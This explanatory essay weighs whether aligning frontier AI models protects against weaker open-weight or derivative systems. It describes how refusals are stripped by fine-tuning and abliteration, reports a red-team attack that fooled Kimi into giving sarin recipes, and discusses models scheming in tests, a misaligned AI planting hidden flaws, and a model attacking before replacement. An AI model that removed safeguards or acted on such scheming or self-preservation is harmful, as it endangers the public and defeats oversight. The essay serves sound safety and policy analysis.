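# Is aligning the most capable AI models enough when others build weaker ones?

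## What is being asked and how weaker systems get built

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that reasons in written steps before it answers. Customers could send it questions, but the model itself stayed on machines OpenAI controlled. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download, run privately and change. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes R1 as comparable to o1 on a number of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. The pattern has continued. Moonshot, another Chinese company, concedes that its downloadable model Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall, but says that it beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).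 The same thing happened in hacking in 2026 with the open model GLM-5.3.

Most AI safety work focuses on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, which a few companies build and usually keep to themselves. The question is whether that work also protects people from the weaker systems that others build later, often with much less care.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers and small firms benefit greatly because they can study the model closely, adapt it to a minor language or to medical notes, and keep private data on their own machines. But the developer loses control over how the model is used. A company that runs a closed model can monitor its use, ban accounts and fix a fault for every user at once. It cannot do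 any of this for copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, and it cannot recall them.

### Alignment and safeguards

Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers intend, which includes refusing to help with serious harm. This definition covers two properties, and a model can have one without the other. The first is alignment in the narrow sense, which means that the model has no harmful aims of its own. It does not deceive the people who run it or work around their instructions to reach a goal it acquired by accident in training. The second is having safeguards, which limit what a harmful user can get out of the model. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between two goals of technical safeguards, preventing misuse and preventing malfunction.

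Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on everyone else. A model that helps its owner plan a poisoning is directly aligned but not socially aligned. So even if a laboratory completely solved direct alignment and every developer adopted the solution, people with bad intentions could still have obedient models. The two kinds of alignment do affect each other, though. Bengio and colleagues report that models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, so a person who tampers with a model's safeguards may also change its aims.

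Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights by training it to refuse harmful requests or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Other safeguards operate outside the weights, including filters on questions and answers, monitoring, and checks on who the customer is. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave these external safeguards out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls them trivial to disable, though still useful against accidents and unskilled users. Removing the safeguards in the weights takes some work, and how much depends on the method.

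### Routes to a weaker system

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. To strip out refusals, a person needs the weights, some computing power and a set of examples in which a model complies with harmful requests. Developers have tried to train models to resist this tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute finds that an attacker can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also wear down safety training, so a firm that fine-tunes a model for legal work may make it less safe by accident.

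An attacker does not always need a model's weights. Many companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack that worked on both Llama-2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one. The paper concludes that restricting downloads leaves the deeper weakness in place. That is fair, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect a customer's data and close the account, which is not possible when someone fine-tunes downloaded weights privately.

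Abliteration removes a model's refusals without further training. The person editing the model compares its internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, isolates the pattern associated with refusal, and alters the weights so that the pattern no longer forms. This requires the weights, a list of prompts and modest hardware. Most users will never do it themselves, because they can download models that others have already altered. Stephen Casper, a safeguards researcher at MIT, said in a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that a search for "uncensored" or "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned some 7,000 results. CBS News later found more than 8,000 for "abliterated" alone. Many of these listings are probably the same model in different formats.

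Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The builder needs a student model that has already completed its expensive initial training, and enough access to the teacher to collect its answers. The builder doesn't need the teacher's weights, so closed models can be distilled too. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek's V3 on R1's outputs, excluding V3's initial training. They also mention strong results from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can spread existing abilities at low cost, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier, because the strongest models have no stronger teacher to copy.

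Adding agent software gives a model tools, memory and the ability to act in many steps, without changing its weights. A model that could only describe a task can then attempt it. Open versions are free to download, though using them takes programmers' time and, for long runs, computing power. Unlike the other routes, which mostly make a system less restrained, this one makes it more capable, so a test of the model alone can understate what somebody will later build on it.

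The person who controls the software also writes the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, used these instructions to attack Moonshot's Kimi 2.6. CBS News reports that over a week, Mindgard's researcher persuaded the model that it was in a test environment and got it to produce recipes for chemical weapons such as sarin. It is unclear whether the recipes would have worked, and Mindgard has a commercial interest in alarming results.

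Independent training is the expensive route. A developer reads the published methods, gathers data and trains a model from nothing. For a leading system this now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the first stage alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A system that only has to match last year's frontier costs less, though it remains a project for companies and states. Once one of them publishes its weights, everybody else is back to the cheap routes. (Theft is a different problem, since it would hand over a frontier model itself. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.)

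Here, "derivative system" means any weaker system that a third party builds from public components. The term covers modified copies, made by fine-tuning or abliterating existing weights or wrapping them in agent software, but also distilled models and independently trained ones. This wider meaning makes the problem harder. The original developer's safety work may survive in a modified copy, but an independently trained model may never have had any, in which case making another company's safety training more durable would not help.

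### What would count as enough

Aligning the strongest models is enough if no catastrophe follows from the systems that are not aligned. A catastrophe here is harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of services that a whole country depends on, or a loss of control over AI that people cannot reverse. This standard assumes, for the sake of argument, that the frontier laboratories succeed in aligning their own models. It also excludes some very serious harm that weaker systems already do. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. The dispute is about whether weaker systems could also cause a catastrophe.

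The harm must also be one that the weaker system made possible. If an attacker could have done the same with a textbook and a search engine, the system added nothing. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) concedes that nobody yet knows how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Also, if each release is judged only against the one before and looks only slightly worse, every release passes, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the small increases can add up to a large one.

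### Best shot or weakest link

When many people contribute to a protection they all share, their contributions usually add up, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that they need not. With a best-shot good, the strongest contribution determines how well everyone is protected. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough. With a weakest-link good, the weakest contribution determines it, as when each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. If developers 1 to *n* put in safety efforts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, total protection is max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) in the first case and min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) in the second.

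Suppose nine developers score 2 out of 10 for safety and one scores 9. Under the best-shot rule, the world's safety equals the highest score, 9, and the most useful step is to raise the leader to 10. Under the weakest-link rule, it equals the lowest score, 2, and raising the leader does not change it.

Others have applied these ideas to AI, but not to the same things. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats countries as possible weakest links, because unsafe development in any one of them could endanger the rest. It treats research breakthroughs, such as a way to prove mathematically that software behaves as intended, as possible best shots. Earlier, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) reviewed how such problems arise in AI. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February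 2022)*, cooperation can be harder or easier depending on factors such as whether one actor or some combination of actors determines the outcome. The present argument goes a step further than these sources by applying Hirshleifer's terms to a strong model and the weaker ones behind it.

Some parts of safety depend on the strongest contribution anyone makes (a "best shot"), and others on the weakest (a "weakest link"). Knowledge of an alignment method is a best shot, because one discovery serves everyone. Applying the method is a weakest link, because each developer has to use it and each later user has to leave it in place. Defence can be either kind. If an aligned frontier model finds the flaws in widely used software and the owners repair them in time, the strongest contribution protects everyone. If a single release of a dangerous pathogen is enough for disaster and nothing stops its spread,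 the least careful developer sets the level of risk. Because the rule depends on the harm, a single answer for hacking, biological weapons and runaway systems is unlikely to be right.

### Five conditions for a catastrophe

For the gap between aligned frontier models and everything else to end in catastrophe, all of the following must hold:

1. The derivative system lacks the original's safety, because somebody removed it, copying failed to carry it over, or nobody put it in.
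2. The system crosses a danger threshold, the level of ability at which it can contribute to a given catastrophic harm. The threshold does not move when the frontier does.
3. It crosses before protection is in place. The time available depends on the capability lag, the delay between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and a freely available one reaching it, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts at only several months.
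4. Defenders cannot contain the attack or accident once it begins.
5. A user, or the system itself acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it, then causes the harm.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses four similar dimensions: the setting where people deploy a model, the source of the threat, the ability the model supplies, and society's resilience. Timing is a separate condition in the chain, because a weak system that is dangerous in March can be harmless by December if the repairs arrive in between.

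The outcome requires all five conditions, so preventing any one of them is enough to avoid it, which favours the optimist. The overall probability is the probability of the first condition, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If each of these probabilities were 50%, the product would be about 3%, and if each were 90%, it would be about 59%. Moderate disagreements about the conditions therefore produce a very large disagreement about the result.

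Once a dangerous model is free to download and the defences are not ready, the first four conditions hold for everyone at once, and only the last depends on the individual user. If 1,000 people could carry out an attack, and each independently had a 0.1% chance of trying and succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one successful attack that year would be about 63%. These figures are invented, but they show why a low rate of ill will is little reassurance when many people have access.

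*Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has not occurred so far, and warns against taking this as evidence of safety. Read literally, the warning goes too far. Years of downloads without a disaster show that at least one of the conditions for catastrophe was not met for the models of those years, though not which one. If determined attackers were rare or defences were good, the record offers some reassurance about the next model too. If the models were just too weak, it offers almost none, because ability changes with each new release.

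## The case that aligning the strongest models is enough

Few people explicitly defend this claim. Researchers who lean towards it have argued for parts of it, mostly in forum posts and replies to critics, and with many caveats. Together, the parts make a serious case. Leading laboratories encounter each new danger before anyone else can build models that pose it, which gives them time to prepare. Aligned systems can then hold off the unaligned ones, which start with few resources and have no obvious way to gain a majority. A failure in the most capable models might be impossible to repair, but if a weaker model fails, stronger ones are still there to deal with it.

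### Warning from the frontier

In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Dickson spent a week at Constellation, a centre where many AI safety researchers work, and asked several of them why nearly all research on loss of control over AI dealt with models inside the big laboratories. In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, Dickson (2025) reports that most of them worried much less about open models. They expected any loss of control to appear first in closed models, because those are more capable. They thought this lead would give the world time to react, and that developers would stop publishing weights, or governments would make them stop, before a dangerous model was released.

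Dickson thinks this view is wrong, but the reasoning he reports for it is sensible. If a certain level of ability makes a model dangerous, the strongest model normally reaches that level first, and its developer can test for the danger. But a laboratory that has aligned its model well will see less misbehaviour than someone who later builds an equally able model carelessly, so to learn what the careless version might do, the laboratory has to test its own model with the safeguards removed.

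A warning can also come too late for models that are already public. A commenter on Dickson's 2025 post gives the example of Llama 3 405B, a large open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. Nobody could have turned it into a reasoning model when it came out, but by February 2025 anyone could do so cheaply. Even if developers stop publishing models on the day a frontier model shows a dangerous ability, people will still have the older models, and new techniques might raise some of those to the same level.

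Writing in early 2025, Dickson doubted that a laboratory would tell anyone about a warning sign, that developers agree on what counts as one, that rivals would stop publishing, or that governments would step in. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published accounts of incidents in 2026 in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems, so his doubt about disclosure now looks too strong. But those incidents had outside victims. A company could keep quiet for much longer about a dangerous ability it found in an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company would have been harmed.

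Even disclosure might not be enough. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and has made some of the best arguments for the optimistic side, wrote in 2024 that he was "not so sure" evidence of dangerous misalignment would make developers slow down. The fight over SB 1047, a proposed Californian law on AI safety, had made him more cynical. Experts could not agree on what was in the bill, so he saw little hope of quick agreement on something as confusing as a model's motives.

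Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a more hopeful account of how governments would come to act. He expects hacking to frighten people before biological weapons do, because it needs no laboratory and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he predicts intense pressure on governments to intervene, and restrictions on open models unless somebody can guarantee that users cannot train them to hack. Governments would then learn to restrict open models before those models could help with something worse. This works only if people are frightened early enough and the restrictions reach developers in every country that publishes strong models.

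The warning is also less useful if the lead is short. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that closed models would pull far ahead of open ones because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. Dickson replies in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …* (2025) that the gap seemed to be closing, and cites an estimate of about a year from the research group Epoch AI. The Singapore Consensus's 2026 figure of only several months supports Dickson. The laboratories still reach new capabilities first, so the premise holds, but their lead has not grown as Aschenbrenner expected.

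### Aligned systems as defenders

In a comment on Dickson's 2025 post, Shlegeris wrote that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have aligned or controlled their models, even while others build misaligned AI with no safeguards. (Controlling a model means limiting the harm it could do even if it is misaligned.) The safer models can defend against attacks from the misaligned ones and compete with them for resources and in research, including safety research.

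Having an aligned strong model makes people safer than they would be without one, however many weaker, unaligned models others build. This is a modest claim and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that aligning the strongest models is enough. For that, the owners of the strong models must use them for defence, the defence must arrive in time, and it must not cost vastly more than the attack.

Suppose protecting a target takes the same resources as attacking one, and attackers have enough to attack one target while defenders have 99 times as much. If there are 50 targets, the defenders can protect them all. If there are 10,000, they can protect only about 1%, and the attackers can choose one of the rest. Software can be easier to protect at this scale because a repair, once written, can be copied to every machine with almost no extra effort, whereas each additional building needs its own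 guards. So a large advantage in resources protects people well against some attacks and poorly against others, for reasons that only partly involve the strength of the defenders' model.

Competition works more slowly but may matter as much. A misaligned system needs money and computing power to grow, and it has to get them while aligned systems already do most of the profitable work. If the aligned systems are better at that work, customers have little reason to pay for anything else. But an aligned system obeys the law, checks with its owner and declines harmful jobs, so it may lose business to one that does none of this. The argument works only if the frontier model's greater ability outweighs that disadvantage.

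### Strategy-stealing

A more exact version of the argument about competition uses the idea from game theory that whoever starts ahead can use any strategy that would have worked for the player behind. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player cannot have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second, since an extra mark on the board never hurts.

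Paul Christiano applied this to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". This roughly means resources they can later use for whatever they want, such as money, computing power or allies. If an unaligned system with 1% of the world's resources discovers that the fastest way to grow is to build data centres in deserts, the people with the other 99% can do the same, so their share need not shrink.

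For this to work, people need AI that is as good at gaining influence for them as an unaligned AI is at gaining it for itself. That is a demanding form of alignment. When Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, asked in the comments about the word "assumption", Christiano explained that he meant something one assumes for the sake of an argument, for example to show that a particular design would turn out acceptably if the assumption held. So anyone who uses it to show that weaker systems are harmless still has to show that it is true.

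Dai's main objection was that people make mistakes, and an AI that defers to them will carry those mistakes out. A user may never approve the best plan if it is too subtle for them to understand, while an unaligned rival needs nobody's approval. Christiano answered that he was imagining a user who tells the AI to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits, rather than one who gives narrow instructions such as "start a car company". The AI would then use everything its unaligned rivals knew to judge which resources were worth having. Dai suspected him of switching between a narrow idea of what users want when arguing for safety and a broad one when arguing for competitiveness. Christiano denied that this hid an important problem, though he accepted that his terms were confusing.

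He did concede that the assumption could fail if people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time", which matters a good deal for weaker systems. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, which is more sympathetic to the assumption, argues that humanity starts with all the power and can lose it only by first giving some up irreversibly, which is a mistake if people want to keep it. This argument is more reassuring about a sudden seizure of power than about a thousand companies that each put a cheap, badly tested agent in charge of their accounts to save money that quarter.

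### How long 1% stays small

What if aligned systems copy well, but not perfectly? Suppose unaligned systems start with 1% of the world's resources and aligned ones with 99%. The unaligned ones grow faster, so that the ratio of their resources to the aligned systems' rises by 10% a year. After *t* years the ratio is

(1/99) × 1.1ᵗ

The two sides are equal when this ratio reaches 1, at *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 years. The unaligned share is only about 2.6% after ten years and about 6.4% after twenty. If the two sides grow at the same rate, as they would with perfect copying, the share stays at 1%.

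Forty-eight years is plenty of time to notice the problem and respond. These numbers are invented, though, and the answer depends heavily on the growth advantage. If the ratio doubled every year, the two sides would be equal in under seven years, and if it rose by 10% a month, in about four. Still, a side that holds 99% of everything has to be outcompeted quite badly, or for a long time, before it loses its majority.

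But a group can cause some disasters without controlling most of the world's resources. Suppose it costs 0.001% of those resources to make and release a deadly engineered virus. Measured against yearly world output, that is more than a billion dollars, which is a generous budget. The unaligned side, with 1% of the world's resources, has a thousand times that amount on the first day, so its growth rate and the 48 years no longer matter. The aligned side cannot protect itself by copying the strategy, because releasing another virus would not stop the first. If the whole world gets richer, the unaligned side's 1% buys more.

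So strategy-stealing is about who ends up with most of the future, and has little bearing on whether everyone survives until then. It can help with harms that grow with an attacker's share of resources, such as a slow economic takeover. When a harm takes only a small, fixed amount of resources to cause, the attacker's share hardly matters, and the outcome depends on whether anyone can stop the attack or limit the damage.

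An advantage in computing power does not make aligning the strongest models enough. In the discussion under Dickson's 2025 post, one reader pointed to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. On this reader's account, the lasting advantage is the amount of computing power available for running models, which nobody gives away by publishing weights. Another reader answered that clear instructions for a weapon, plus some help with laboratory errors, take only a trivial amount of computing. The advantage therefore provides almost no protection against an attacker who needs only that kind of guidance, though it does help against one who needs a million agents working for a year.

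Shlegeris, who argues for defence by aligned systems, limits the argument in much the same way. In *Two different meanings of “misuse”*, he describes one kind of misuse as weak actors gaining abilities that greatly increase the harm they can do. He says this is only a huge problem if AI does not also greatly increase other people's ability to defend themselves. His standard example of a case where defence might fail in this way is terrorists using AI to design biological weapons.

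### Failures that nobody can repair

Most of what people fear from a runaway AI is worse if it happens inside a leading laboratory. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Shlegeris said that a misaligned AI there might influence the training of future models or plant hidden flaws in military technology it was helping to build. The developer might then use the misaligned model to check its successor. A weaker system running on rented machines has none of that access, and stronger systems that are still aligned can be used against it.

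This is a good reason to secure the frontier first, but it doesn't show that aligning the strongest models is enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a frontier failure has a 1% chance of happening and would destroy everything, while a weaker system's failure has a 20% chance and would do a hundredth as much damage. The expected losses are 1% and 0.2%, so the frontier deserves more attention. But the 0.2% remains after the frontier is safe. And if the weaker system's failure would do a tenth as much damage, its expected loss would be 2%, which is larger than the frontier's.

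The case for aligning only the strongest models also assumes that weak systems do little damage when they fail. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that early rogue systems may be only as strong as humanity, or weaker, and may attack anyway. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model facing replacement within months might have to act as soon as it had any chance of winning, rather than wait until it was sure. Such an attack might include mass hacking of power, finance and communications. The paper's argument is about misaligned frontier models, but the same reasoning would apply to a weaker system that a better one was about to replace, and that system could do enormous damage even if it lost.

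### Why AI 2027 leaves out open models

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might automate its own research and build AI far beyond human ability. The scenario leaves out open models. Dickson objected to this in his critique, and Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied in the comments. Their exchange is the clearest public statement of the view that weaker systems will not matter much.

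Kokotajlo began with the years up to 2027, when the scenario has no engineered super-viruses. He said this was because open models would not be good enough to make one on their own, and few groups wanted one. He would become a lot more concerned if somebody convinced him that, say, ten groups would love to build such a virus and lacked only the know-how a language model could supply. This condition is helpful because people can investigate whether such groups exist. It is also a low bar, since ten groups worldwide is not many.

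Dickson then asked why the scenario treats a danger as terrifying in one year and doesn't mention it in the next. In February 2028 of the scenario, a fictional model called Safer-3 can supply plans for mirror life, which might wipe out much of the natural world. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. If open models trail by a year, anyone could have the same plans by February 2029.

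Kokotajlo said "I'm not confident", but answered that the world would have changed too much by then. A minor laboratory might publish an equivalent of the February 2027 model during 2028, though this was not guaranteed, given the obvious risks. By that time, however, an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the military. They would probably detect any terrorist group building a biological weapon, especially once they had access to American intelligence data. If a group still made mirror life, the superintelligences would be able to stop it, or at worst keep people safe while it spread.

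Elsewhere in the thread, Kokotajlo argued that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, is long enough to make open models irrelevant. This is the best reply to the objection that the gap is short in months. If frontier research ran ten times faster, a one-year lead would equal ten years of progress at the old pace. Dickson said he had seen no serious attempt to justify Kokotajlo's claim. Kokotajlo agreed that it depended on how fast AI takes off, and referred him to the research published alongside the scenario.

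I think the speed of research helps the defender less than this suggests, because defences also have to be physically built. After ten years' worth of vaccine design, someone would still have to build the factories. The reply also only covers the period after the superintelligences arrive. If an open model can help with a catastrophe before then, there is no army of superintelligences to stop it, and the argument depends entirely on Kokotajlo's earlier point that few people would try. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), Dickson argues that we are already in this situation, since leading models can give some early help towards biological weapons and the army of superintelligences "is nowhere to be found".

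### Who would allow the surveillance

Dickson's other objection is political. He thinks Kokotajlo's reply needs a democratic superpower to watch most or all users of open models across the world, and to use force against some of them, by about 2028. He compares this to a lighter version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon", a thought experiment in which near-total surveillance is used to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation. Such a system never appears in the scenario, and one country could not impose it on all the others without their cooperation, even if it had the technical means.

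The people who run the strongest models may not want it either. Dickson quotes *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which suggests that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should in some cases count as a crime against humanity. Amodei can consistently oppose that and favour narrower policing. But the optimist cannot assume that companies and governments will use aligned AI in whatever way the defence requires, or that an aligned model would comply.

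Kokotajlo's reply may require less surveillance than Dickson thinks. A group that makes a biological weapon has to buy equipment, order materials and communicate, all of which leaves traces. Watching suppliers and known extremists is a far smaller job than watching everyone who has downloaded a model, but it also catches fewer people. Someone working alone with common equipment and a private copy of a model reveals very little until late, and a purely digital attack involves no suspicious purchases.

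Kokotajlo largely confirmed Dickson's suspicion about force. He said that in the scenario's "race" ending, where the companies do not slow down, the leading side would realistically strike first against rivals that posed a real threat, including terrorist groups and other companies. He thought most rivals would pose no real threat, and said the scenario had left out the strikes for lack of space. So the protection he describes would sometimes mean attacking people for what they might do with a model they had downloaded. He did not say who would decide which groups were dangerous enough to attack.

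His other line of defence, limiting the damage after an attack, avoids most of this because stockpiling masks and repairing software don't require spying on anyone. If this protection can be good enough, the case for relying on the strongest models is much easier to accept, because it no longer depends on catching every attacker.

The case still depends on the strong models arriving in time. In a critique of *AI 2027*, Dickson points out that if the leading laboratories slow down to align their systems properly, everyone waits longer for what he calls "the superintelligent AI policeman", while developers of open models need not slow down. A pause might well be worth it, since a misaligned policeman would be worse than none, but weaker systems would meanwhile be catching up with a defence that had stopped improving.

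## The case that weaker systems leave a gap

A model that can talk an amateur through making a nerve agent is just as dangerous after somebody builds a better one. People who think weaker systems leave a gap conclude from this that danger depends on a system's absolute level of ability, so a system far behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

Write *F*(*t*) for the ability of the strongest model at time *t*, *L* for the capability lag and *T* for the threshold. The best freely available model has the ability that the frontier had *L* earlier, so it becomes dangerous when

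*F*(*t* − *L*) ≥ *T*

The current lead of frontier models in ability does not affect when a free model passes the threshold. If frontier models passed it in January and the free model lags them by six months, the free model passes it in July, even if frontier models have doubled in ability by then.

The optimist can accept all of this and still say that the lead matters, because defenders can use the stronger model to stop an attack or limit the damage. So the dispute is about whether that works for every catastrophe a weaker system could cause, since a single exception would be enough to leave a gap.

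### Easy nukes

The best-known version of the argument concerns technology in general. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) starts from the luck that nuclear weapons are hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both very difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

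Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have made the same discovery, and before long any inventive science student could have made it too. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass. Bostrom expects they would still have lost many cities to extortionists, nihilists and people who were curious.

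If a man could destroy his own city with a battery, a superpower's 10,000 hydrogen bombs would not protect the people who live there, even though the superpower is far stronger than he is.

Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability. It exists when a technology is so destructive and easy to use that a few people make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, given how little states can do to prevent crimes. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual", meaning those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

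Bostrom then compares two technologies that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to use. The first produces a single small atomic bomb, and he thinks most cities would probably survive if this were possible. The second produces a germ that can kill billions after one release, and he thinks it would probably lead to the destruction of civilisation within a few years. So the more damage one success does, the harder a technology can be to use and still threaten everyone.

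The comparison with AI is imperfect. In the thought experiment, the secret is the only barrier because everybody already has glass and batteries. A language model supplies knowledge and skilled labour, but someone with a perfect explanation of a real atomic bomb would still need plutonium. The argument therefore applies best where know-how is the main obstacle. Hacking is the clearest case because the model can do the work itself, while a biological weapon also takes materials and practical skill. Bostrom leaves open whether there is a civilisation-destroying technology to be discovered, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that there is none.

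### Four problems with leaving it to the laboratories

Optimists expect the leading laboratories to encounter each danger first, and the world to act before an open model poses the same danger. In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, Dickson lists four ways this could fail.

A laboratory might find a danger and keep it secret. Writing in early 2025, Dickson thought Anthropic had probably made the industry's strongest disclosure promises, but even those covered only models it had released. The company could have discovered something alarming in a model still under development and stayed silent without breaking those promises.

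A laboratory that does speak up has to persuade others that its discovery is serious, and researchers have no agreed standard for judging this. In December 2024 a team tested whether leading models would scheme, or pursue goals while hiding them from the people in charge, and found that five did so when it gave them an advantage. Researchers disagreed about whether this was worrying, and Dickson says that senior policymakers showed almost no concern. One of the five was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone had been able to download since July, so in this case testing the closed models gave no advance warning.

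One developer may also keep publishing open models when the others stop. Dickson cites Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who argued in 2024 that open models should be safer against unintended harm because more people can examine them, and says DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba took a similar position at the time. He reasons that one powerful open model creates roughly the same risk as if every model of its class were open, which is a fair approximation because anyone can copy the file without limit. This makes voluntary restraint fragile. If ten developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

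Governments might step in, but none had committed to doing so. California's SB 1047 contained fairly modest rules on open models, but the computer scientist Andrew Ng called it an attack on open source, and an industry alliance that includes IBM, Meta, Intel and AMD also objected. A law would have to apply almost everywhere, because companies could move the work to a country without one. Governments would also have to agree on it within the capability lag. Even then, somebody might leak the weights. In 2023 Meta offered a Llama model only to approved researchers, and within a week a copy was on the message board 4chan.

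Dickson calls open source software one of humanity's most important public goods, and he doesn't conclude that governments should ban open models. He doubts that a ban could work without extreme surveillance, and he complains that people treat one as the fallback plan without asking whether anyone could carry it out.

The optimist's position is slightly stronger than the list of four problems suggests, because the world needs disclosure, agreement on what was found, and then either voluntary restraint or regulation, not both. A frightening enough disclosure would also make each later step more likely. But agreement still looks distant. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an industry letter in favour of open weights that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said instead that it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities".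 According to the essay, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

### A release that nobody can recall

A company that finds it has published a dangerous open-weight model can delete the download page, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a pilot study by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism in which almost a third of the models' responses offered meaningful help with preparing a terrorist attack, despite the guardrails. A company can fix that in a closed model. The article presents open-weight models as a greater concern because people can probably remove the guardrails from all of them, which makes a release "potentially catastrophically irreversible".

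The number of copies is also growing. In the Harvard Gazette's interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper said that the right search on Hugging Face now finds 15,000 models with their refusals removed, up from the roughly 7,000 he cited about a year earlier.

This makes the two possible mistakes very unequal. If a developer waits six months and the model turns out to be harmless, researchers and small firms have gone without a useful tool for that time. That is a real loss, but they get the tool in the end. If the developer publishes straight away and the model turns out to be dangerous, no later decision can put things right. A developer who is unsure therefore has a reason to wait even when the model is probably safe, as long as it will learn something by waiting.

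But the danger from a release can end even if the release can't be undone. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening, then closing once protection becomes good enough and cheap enough. If no protection is possible, they stay open permanently. So how serious an irreversible release is depends on whether a defence is possible and how long it takes to build.

### The arithmetic of many users

Suppose 10,000 people and organisations independently run a capable system without safeguards. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, through malice or carelessness. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

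1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Each of these operators would cause a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 years, but together they would cause one about every ten years. If the number of operators grows tenfold, each has to become ten times safer to keep the total risk the same. A laboratory that runs its own model doesn't have this problem, because it is a single operator.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is invented, but it can be broken into parts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt it, how often they succeed and how bad the result is. If one operator in 1,000 makes an attempt each year and one attempt in 100 succeeds, each operator's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. If a better model then raises the success rate to one in 10, the yearly risk from all operators combined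 rises from 9.5% to about 63%, even though the operators are no more malicious.

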